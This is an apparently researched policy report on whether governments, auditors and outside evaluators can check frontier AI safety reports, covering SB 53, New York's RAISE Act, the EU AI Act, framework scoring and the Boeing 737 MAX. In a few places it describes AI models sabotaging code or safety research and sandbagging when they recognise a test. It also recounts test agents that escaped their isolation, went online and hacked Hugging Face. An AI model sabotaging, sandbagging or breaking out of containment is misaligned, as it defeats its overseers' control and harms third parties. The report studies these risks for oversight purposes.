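# Who can check AI safety reports: technical capacity in government and among independent evaluators

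## AI safety reports and the people who check them

AI safety reports are documents in which a developer describes the dangers an AI model could pose, the tests it ran to look for them, and the safeguards it put in place. The largest developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began publishing these reports voluntarily. California has required them by law since January 2026, the European Union requires its own version, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Nearly all the reports concern "frontier" models, the most capable of their day. They address severe dangers, including help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape the control of the people running them.

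A company that writes a safety report on its AI model also earns money from that model. This is a good reason for someone else to check the report, though it doesn't by itself make the report wrong. Checking involves several different jobs.

### Three kinds of report

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks the company tests for, how much of a dangerous ability is too much, and what the company does when a model reaches that point. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version is about twenty pages long. It names three kinds of ability to track (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical", and commits OpenAI to safeguards once a model crosses one. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides whether to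 accept them.

A system card is released with a particular model and gives its test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has more than two hundred pages. Its chapters cover the model's general ability, whether it refuses harmful requests, how it behaves when it operates software by itself, signs of deception or hidden goals, its possible welfare, and the tests tied to the thresholds in Anthropic's framework.

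In a risk report, the developer has to argue for a conclusion about whether the model is safe, whereas every line of a system card can be true without the whole making such an argument. Anthropic published a risk report of around fifty pages on the same model. The *Sabotage Risk Report* assesses only whether the model, while doing ordinary work for Anthropic or its customers, could quietly undermine that work in a way that later contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic describes what the model can do, the evidence about its goals, and how the company monitors it. It then examines particular routes to harm, such as planting flaws in code or doing deliberately poor safety research, and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, later reviewed the report.

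### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the risks of models it runs only in-house, and the security of its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

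The developer must also publish a "transparency report" with each new model, and a system card can serve as this report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

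SB 53 lets a company publish summaries instead of the tests themselves, and a statement that no third party took part would apparently satisfy its provision on evaluators. Companies may also redact material as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The act doesn't give the receiving office a right to ask for that version, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

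Developers also send California two kinds of report that the public does not see, because both are exempt from the state's public records law. A large developer sends a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 15 days.

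The internal-use summaries matter because a system card published at release is poorly suited to catching risks that arise before then. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual blocks on cyberattacks switched off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

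The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency, receives these filings. A budget paper from California Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 5 lists Recovery, Response Operations and the Seismic Safety Commission among Cal OES's divisions. Cal OES also oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, and the AI portal is on that centre's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

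SB 53 gives Cal OES no technical staff for the job. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last days in the legislature, cites an estimate of eight new posts, all in the state's Department of Justice, for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus some money for outside consultants. The estimate includes nothing for Cal OES and seems to date from an earlier draft, in which incident reports went to the Attorney General. Cal OES may still hire or borrow specialists, but the statute doesn't require it to.

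The statute requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send in, but it contains no matching duty to review the quarterly summaries, or the frameworks and system cards on company websites. Instead, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if the company publishes something materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt. Somebody has to notice a falsehood before the Attorney General can act on it, and the act's best provision for this is its whistleblower protection, which lets employees who work on these risks take evidence to the Attorney General without retaliation.

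New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical. However, the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. It's too early to know whether a court would treat this difference as significant.

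New York's confidential filings are also similar to California's, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The filings go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On paper, DIGIT is stronger than the office that receives California's filings. It can write rules, including rules that require further reporting or publication, and it charges its operating costs to large developers in proportional shares, so its funding doesn't depend on the state budget in the usual way. However, the act doesn't require it to have engineers, testers or computing power, and, as in California, the duty to review covers only incident reports. DIGIT's first full-time hire was a technology lawyer, Spangler (2026) reported in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time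 hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Registration for large developers opened on 10 November, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

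Most of the detail about documents is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. A signatory writes a safety framework and, for each model, a "model report" that justifies the decision to put the model on the market. It sends both to the AI Office with few redactions. The public is entitled only to summarised versions, and only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California does nearly the reverse, giving the public the main documents and the state office little beyond information about incidents and internal use.

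The AI Act requires the Commission to develop expertise through the AI Office and provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support it, but doesn't specify how many specialists the office itself must have, or what kind. The requirements for member states are firmer, since their national authorities must have enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI.

The situation in the United States may change soon. Illinois has gone further than either of the other two states. Its governor signed a law in July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes the law's main new requirement, a yearly audit of each frontier developer's safety practices by an independent third party. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies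 in September to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors stationed inside companies, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) covered the wide-ranging recommendations Newsom released on 18 November, which are not yet binding. However, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and California's SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

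### Four checks on one claim

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "The model cannot break into a company's network without human help." This is a rule-out claim, which means it claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Safety reports depend heavily on such claims. A reader can ask four questions to decide whether to believe this one.

One check is whether the report contains what the law and the developer's own framework require. If the framework lists autonomous hacking among the risks to test for, for example, the reader checks that the report gives a result for it. The reader also checks that the report mentions whether outsiders took part and explains its redactions. A careful lawyer could do all this from the documents alone, without ever having run a model. The American state laws make this check the easiest, since they consist largely of lists of required contents.

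**Does the argument hold?** Here the reader takes the reported facts as true and asks whether the conclusion follows from them. Suppose the developer had the model attack a practice network twenty times, and it failed every time. This result supports a claim closer to "usually does not succeed" than to "cannot succeed". A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all twenty about 82% of the time, but an attacker who ran it 500 times would have a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once (assuming the attempts are independent). Twenty straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 14%. Whether "usually does not succeed" is good enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

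The result also depends on elicitation, the effort the developer made to draw out the model's full ability. A model with poor tools and little computing power may fail at something that a determined attacker could get it to do. The practice network might also be harder or easier to break into than a real company's. A reader with enough technical knowledge can raise all of these doubts by reading the text, but may not be able to settle them that way.

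**Is the evidence sound?** A score of zero out of twenty could mean that the model lacked the skill, refused to try, ran out of budget, or lost its connection when a tool crashed. It could also mean that the model recognised the test and held back, a problem researchers discuss as evaluation awareness. To find out which happened, someone has to read the transcripts of the attempts and review how the developer graded them. They also have to confirm that the tested model was the version that went on sale. Nearly all of the evidence for these checks is non-public, so they depend on the company granting access.

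Outside testers can check whether a report's results recur by building a different computer network, using different tools and trying to make the model succeed. They need access to the model, often with its safeguards off, because otherwise the test mostly measures refusals. They also need computing power and people who are good at both hacking and working with AI models. One clean success refutes a claim that the model cannot do a task, while another twenty failures make that claim only somewhat more believable.

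A report that passes one check may still fail the others. It can be complete but badly argued, or its argument may be sound but rely on results from a test whose software was broken.

### The possible readers

Among government units, Cal OES, DIGIT and the EU AI Office receive documents by law, while two other bodies mainly do testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but has no regulatory power. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until autumn 2026. The offices legally entitled to the documents are therefore mostly not the ones best equipped to rerun an experiment.

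Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations outside both government and the developer. They have staff who can run the tests and, when a company agrees, access to material the public doesn't see. Academics often have the knowledge to assess a report's arguments critically. They can experiment on any model the public can use, but can seldom test the version without safeguards or a model that a company keeps in-house. Journalists can compare a report with the company's earlier promises, and sometimes have a source who knows what the report left out.

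Insurers and investors stand to lose money if a safety report is wrong. Unlike the other groups that check reports, they can require evidence before they provide insurance or capital. Few of them could judge a transcript of a hacking test, so they would need to pay someone who can.

These readers differ in technical capacity, meaning the people, computing power, tools, access and legal authority that the four checks require. No group has all of it at present, and the three kinds of proposal for closing the gap differ on who should do which check. Some people would rely on publication and count on outside readers to find the faults and impose consequences for them. Others want governments to employ their own technical staff, with the power to demand evidence and rerun tests. Still others would give the work to independent auditors with access to company records.

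## The case for relying on publication and outside readers

The argument for publication is that the testing of AI models is still immature, so a state that wrote detailed technical rules today would probably get some of them wrong. Companies would then be legally required to keep running bad tests. A duty to publish carries less of this risk because the state names only the subjects a company has to cover, and the company chooses and explains its own tests. Anyone who thinks the tests are poor can say so in public.

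California took this route after a more ambitious attempt failed. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have set up a regulatory framework for the largest models, and asked a group of scholars what to do instead. They published their advice the following June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SB 53 grew out of that advice, and staff of a California Assembly committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

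Companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so publishing it costs far less than creating it. Revealing what competitors already know does a developer almost no commercial harm. Bommasani and colleagues think the industry is currently so opaque that it could publish much more before giving up any security or trade secrets worth keeping.

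Publication also brings in many readers. Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have few people to spare for looking. Thousands of outsiders are willing to probe AI models for risks, many more than any company employs or hires to do so. Their expertise varies, so a virologist and a security researcher will find different faults in the same system card. Both can benefit professionally from finding a famous company's mistake.

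Publishing a claim also exposes a company to legal risk if the claim is false, as it does under SB 53. The California report's main cautionary example is the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while its public statements stressed doubt. The companies settled with the states in 1998 for at least $200 billion over the next 25 years. If they had been required to publish their internal research from the beginning, they would have found it much harder to make the public doubt that smoking was harmful.

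Publishing a safety report may do some good before anyone reads it. In its comments on a draft of the California report, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argued that developers will be less willing to skip an important test if they have to admit publicly that they skipped it. But CDT also said that a summary rating a model's risk as "low" or "medium" is of little use, and that developers should give enough scientific detail for independent experts to criticise and repeat the tests. Otherwise, it said, the result is "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures and legislators spend their limited attention on getting them.

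In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues don't think publication is enough by itself. The evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was public from the 1950s, yet tobacco companies still confused people about it. The scholars therefore asked for independent verification of companies' claims, and for legal protection for outsiders who test models, since companies' terms of service often forbid this research. They predicted that disclosure and verification together would lead to a "race to the top" in safety practices. SB 53 adopted their advice on publication but not on verification, and people who cite the report in support of publication alone make the same omission.

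*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, proposes how much developers should publish about tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public would get the high-level findings, the results on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the study's limitations. The full threat models and in-depth methods would go only to "trusted networks", and specific weaknesses in a model would stay private. The Forum has a good reason to restrict these details, because a detailed account of a weapons test could itself help somebody build a weapon. However, readers need the in-depth methods more than anything else to judge whether a test was any good. If companies followed the scheme, outsiders could check a report's conclusions against its stated results but would have to take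 much of the testing on trust.

### What outside readers have found

The simplest check an outsider can make is to compare a company's promises with its conduct. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a new coding model in breach of the company's own safety commitments, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published its commitments and California had made them enforceable.

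Outsiders can also notice when companies change their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn what had changed. These accounts left out 30% of the material changes and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to tell what the change was or whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out or vaguely describe a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

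These percentages deserve some caution because no second person coded the material independently. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the doubtful cases. But the documents and Zhu's coding are public, so anyone who doubts a figure can redo the coding. Companies could also make this work much easier by showing what they changed. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit to its main framework since version 2.2, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

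Readers with more technical knowledge can test a report's argument. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by an outside critic, examines OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI reported results from four biology tests but didn't explain how it reached this conclusion from those results, or what results would have changed that conclusion. The critic could find this gap from the published text alone, but the text didn't provide enough information to determine whether OpenAI's conclusion was right.

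Outsiders can occasionally repeat a company's test. CDT cites a case in which the research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's o3-mini model on a difficult mathematics benchmark and got substantially different results from OpenAI's. However, this was a maths test on a model anyone could use, and tests of dangerous abilities usually need a version of the model without safeguards.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

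SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, has done the most thorough reading of the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

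For each criterion, a company gets one of seven scores, from 0% if its framework never mentions the matter to 100% if the treatment is exemplary. A company scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept from each kind of danger, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. The researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgment of importance, and each of the four groups of criteria counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, which averages to 34%.

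That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has thought of yet, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and few companies in a young industry would document safety as thoroughly as a nuclear plant does. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the typical company could triple its score by adopting promises its competitors have already made. The biggest gap is in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. AI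 companies could close much of that gap with risk committees and internal auditors, which banks and airlines have had for decades.

The study also found some weakening. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version replaced the number and dates with a reference to "historical rates". A company can dispute the importance of a change like this more easily than it can deny making it.

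SaferAI has an interest in the study's results. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the scoring criteria come from an earlier paper that shares an author with the study. The researchers disclose the work for G42 and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's were too generous.

### Grading the companies

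The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI, covers companies' safety practices more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from risk testing to the treatment of whistleblowers.

Seven outside experts graded the companies. Most are professors, among them Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, a founding research director of UK AISI. The institute's staff gave them evidence from public sources up to 3 June 2026, including system cards, news reports and benchmark results, along with answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Each expert graded the domains they knew about, from A to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades and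 kept the individual ones confidential. This method makes good use of expert judgment, but its grades are harder to trace to their reasons than SaferAI's scores are.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares the five companies that both groups assessed. The 2025 column shows SaferAI's scores, and the other two show the index's grades.

| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Framework grade, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
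|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings of frameworks are similar, but they aren't independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks. The framework score and the overall grade differ most for Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI read only the frameworks, where Meta made slightly firmer promises, while the index also covers what companies test, publish and do.

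The experts' most useful findings are about what companies left out. None of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad use inside the company. The experts also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous.

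Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey, and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still run excellent safety tests. These are two indicators out of 37, so they probably don't affect the overall results much.

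### Standards that make reports easier to read

Both projects needed specialists to spend a long time reading. A reporting standard could reduce that work by telling developers which facts to include and readers what to look for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed standard for dangerous abilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

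STREAM is a list of 28 questions, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a given test. The questions include whether the report gives an example question from the test, names the exact version of the model, explains how people did on the same test, and says what result would have led the developer to a different conclusion. If the details would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead.

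In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the list to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve their reports a lot by copying each other. But none of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have proved its conclusion wrong.

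These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (The human scores for one test came from a harder version of it, so that comparison is rough.)

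OpenAI's report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score of 59% on a test about fixing faulty virology procedures. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. When the test's makers later had both models pick out every right answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers hadn't yet published this as their recommended method when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. Still, a reader who didn't know about the two versions would have wrongly concluded that o3 knew no more than o1.

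A reader can notice that a report gives no human scores without knowing any biology. But finding the missing scores, and realising that one set came from a different version of the test, took people who knew the field. A good reporting standard would require developers to supply this information, which they already have. That would make gaps easier to spot, but judging what developers report would still take expertise.

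Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, now well over a year old, and had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed. Other groups are extending the idea. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that companies report how well their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including how often they block harmless requests. In August, NTI (2026) published plans for a working group that will define what a report on a biological test must contain for others to reproduce or validate the result.

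### The objection that nobody has verified anything

All of these readers depend on what companies choose to write. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The graders acknowledge similar limits in their own work. Stelling and colleagues note that a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute admits that it "must assume official reports are truthful". McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess how well a company reports a test, not how good the test was. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), on a newer format for summarising published test results, warns that developers may pass off complete paperwork as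 evidence of rigorous testing.

Outside readers can do the first of the four checks well, since they can see whether a report contains what it should. They can do part of the second, because some bad arguments are evident from the text. They can seldom do the third, because a published score looks the same whether or not the test behind it worked.

Supporters of publication can fairly reply that the first check is worth doing when the best framework in the industry scores 34%, and that it has revealed broken promises and missing tests at very little public expense. Publication also helps inspectors and auditors do the harder checks later, because it gives them definite claims to test. And the threat of a lawsuit can work even if the public can't spot a lie, as long as some employee could report it. These points strongly support making companies publish, but they give much less support for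 relying on publication alone, since an honest mistake that nobody inside the company has noticed will produce neither a whistleblower nor a lawsuit.

Enforcing published promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that has written "may" or "as appropriate" is hard to catch breaking its own framework. Public grading counters this incentive, since both SaferAI and the institute's experts mark vague commitments down. Zhu's count of weakened commitments suggests that bad grades haven't been enough to stop companies from loosening their promises, although it doesn't show how much the fear of being sued contributed.

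## The case for technical staff inside government

An outside reader who suspects that a company's test was broken can say so in public, but a government engineer with legal authority could demand the transcripts, rerun the test and, if the result was bad enough, recommend keeping the model off the market. People who want governments to employ such engineers make four claims. Only the state can force a company to hand over evidence and fix what is wrong. The state also has information about weapons and foreign hackers that it can't share widely. It needs staff who can judge any outside experts it hires. And a regulator that can't judge a company's claims will end up depending on that company.

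All four claims are at least partly true, but some are arguments for legal powers or security clearances, which a government could arrange without employing AI specialists.

### The power to demand evidence

Anyone outside government has to ask a company for its non-public evidence. In a letter to the US Senate, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition complained that companies' recent promises of openness "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. An independent evaluator that finds a serious problem also can't order the company to fix it. It can publish the finding, if its agreement with the company allows that, or refuse to work with the company again.

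The objection is that the state needs lawyers rather than engineers to demand documents. Legislators can also require companies to open their records to people outside government, as Illinois has done with its yearly audits. The people who check safety reports therefore need the state's authority but don't have to work for it.

Supporters can reply that somebody has to know what to demand. A lawyer who asks for "the test results" may get a spreadsheet of scores, when the useful evidence is in the transcripts, the computing budget and the list of runs that crashed. That's a fair point, but a handful of technical advisers could probably tell the lawyers what to ask for.

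Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranked the European Union's legal powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The EU AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and so saw the process from the companies' side.

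The Office can start by requiring a company to hand over documents, including its model reports. If the documents are insufficient, or if the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model. To do this, it can demand access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market.

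The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph put the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request, answering it inaccurately or refusing access to a model. However, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

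The August letters, titled "Simple request for information", used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects providers to have determined whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties.

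Most of this belongs to the first of the four checks, whether the required material exists, and a careful lawyer could do much of it. The Office may not go further for a while. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, also suggests this. Christoph says the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in 2023, and then against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

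Evaluating a model would take much more technical skill than requesting documents, but the AI Act lets the Office appoint independent experts to do it. This option is useful because the unit responsible for these models is small, according to Christoph. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The EU therefore has the legal authority that supporters of in-house expertise want, but it can use that authority while relying mostly on outside experts.

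### What only the state knows

Suppose a developer wants to find out whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A good test would focus on the steps where people trying to build one get stuck, and governments keep the details of those steps secret. The developer therefore can't write the best version of the test or mark the answers.

A government can test AI models itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET also wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the national laboratories to continue their work on tests that use classified data to assess chemical and biological risks.

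This argument is convincing for a short list of dangers but much weaker for other subjects in a safety report, such as whether a model hides its goals or quietly sabotages its developer's research. Most of the leading experts on those subjects work at AI companies, universities and independent evaluators. Companies also have useful intelligence about attackers. CSET mentions that Microsoft works with OpenAI to monitor attack activity, and it recommends that companies and agencies share what they know with each other.

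People don't have to be civil servants to have access to secrets. Private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons. The government owns the information and decides who gets a clearance, but the contractors employ most of the scientists.

Another drawback of secret tests is that outsiders can't check them. If an agency announces that a model passed a classified test, the public has to take the agency's word instead of the company's. CSET accepts that some information about models' abilities needs careful handling, but sees strong reasons to publish even relatively sensitive information, since too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries.

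### Judging the experts it hires

A government can pay contractors to run tests, but it still has to choose the contractors, decide what to ask them, and judge whether to believe their answers. Suppose two firms review the same risk report, and only one thinks the company's monitoring would catch a model planting flaws in code. An official with no technical background might side with the more famous firm, or with the one whose answer causes less trouble. An engineer could read both reviews and ask which firm had tried to get flawed code past the monitor.

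The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes the opposing view that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than a government agency. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. On this view, the government can judge verifiers by their results and doesn't need to follow every detail of their work.

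Judging verifiers by outcomes works well when failures are common. If a restaurant inspector is careless, people get ill within weeks. But the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent are rare, and a careless verifier might work for years before one happened. Until then, the government would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work, which requires someone who understands it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

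Aviation offers an example of what happens when a regulator leaves much of the technical judgment to others. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on just one sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe. But it had delegated much of the work to Boeing under a long-standing system in which a manufacturer's own employees examine and approve designs on the regulator's behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, concludes that safety problems went undetected because Boeing was "essentially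 regulating itself".

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to independently assess Boeing's proposals for certifying it. The FAA had the legal power to demand anything it wanted about MCAS, but it didn't know enough to see that it should. Supporters of in-house expertise have this danger in mind.

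A June 2020 timeline from the US Transportation Department's inspector general shows how this happened. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at lower speeds and move the tail much further. Boeing didn't send the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it anyway, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they hadn't known.

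The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated for 18 months, and its Democratic majority published the results in September 2020. The majority found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example in a dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. It also found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about worrying results from a simulator test and hadn't told the agency.

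The committee had earlier released an FAA analysis from December 2018, between the two crashes. FAA staff had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots about the problem after the first crash, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

These findings support the claim that a regulator needs people who can judge the experts it relies on. They also show that having such people isn't enough. The FAA's own specialists objected and its analysts calculated the danger, but its managers still made the wrong decisions. An AI regulator could hire excellent engineers and repeat this mistake if its managers were free to ignore them.

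The FAA delegated its work to employees of the company it was regulating, so the case is stronger evidence against letting AI developers assess themselves than against using independent auditors, who wouldn't be on the developer's payroll. The FAA also had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff to do all the work itself. When Congress tightened the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over which company employees could act on its behalf.

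### When the regulator depends on the company

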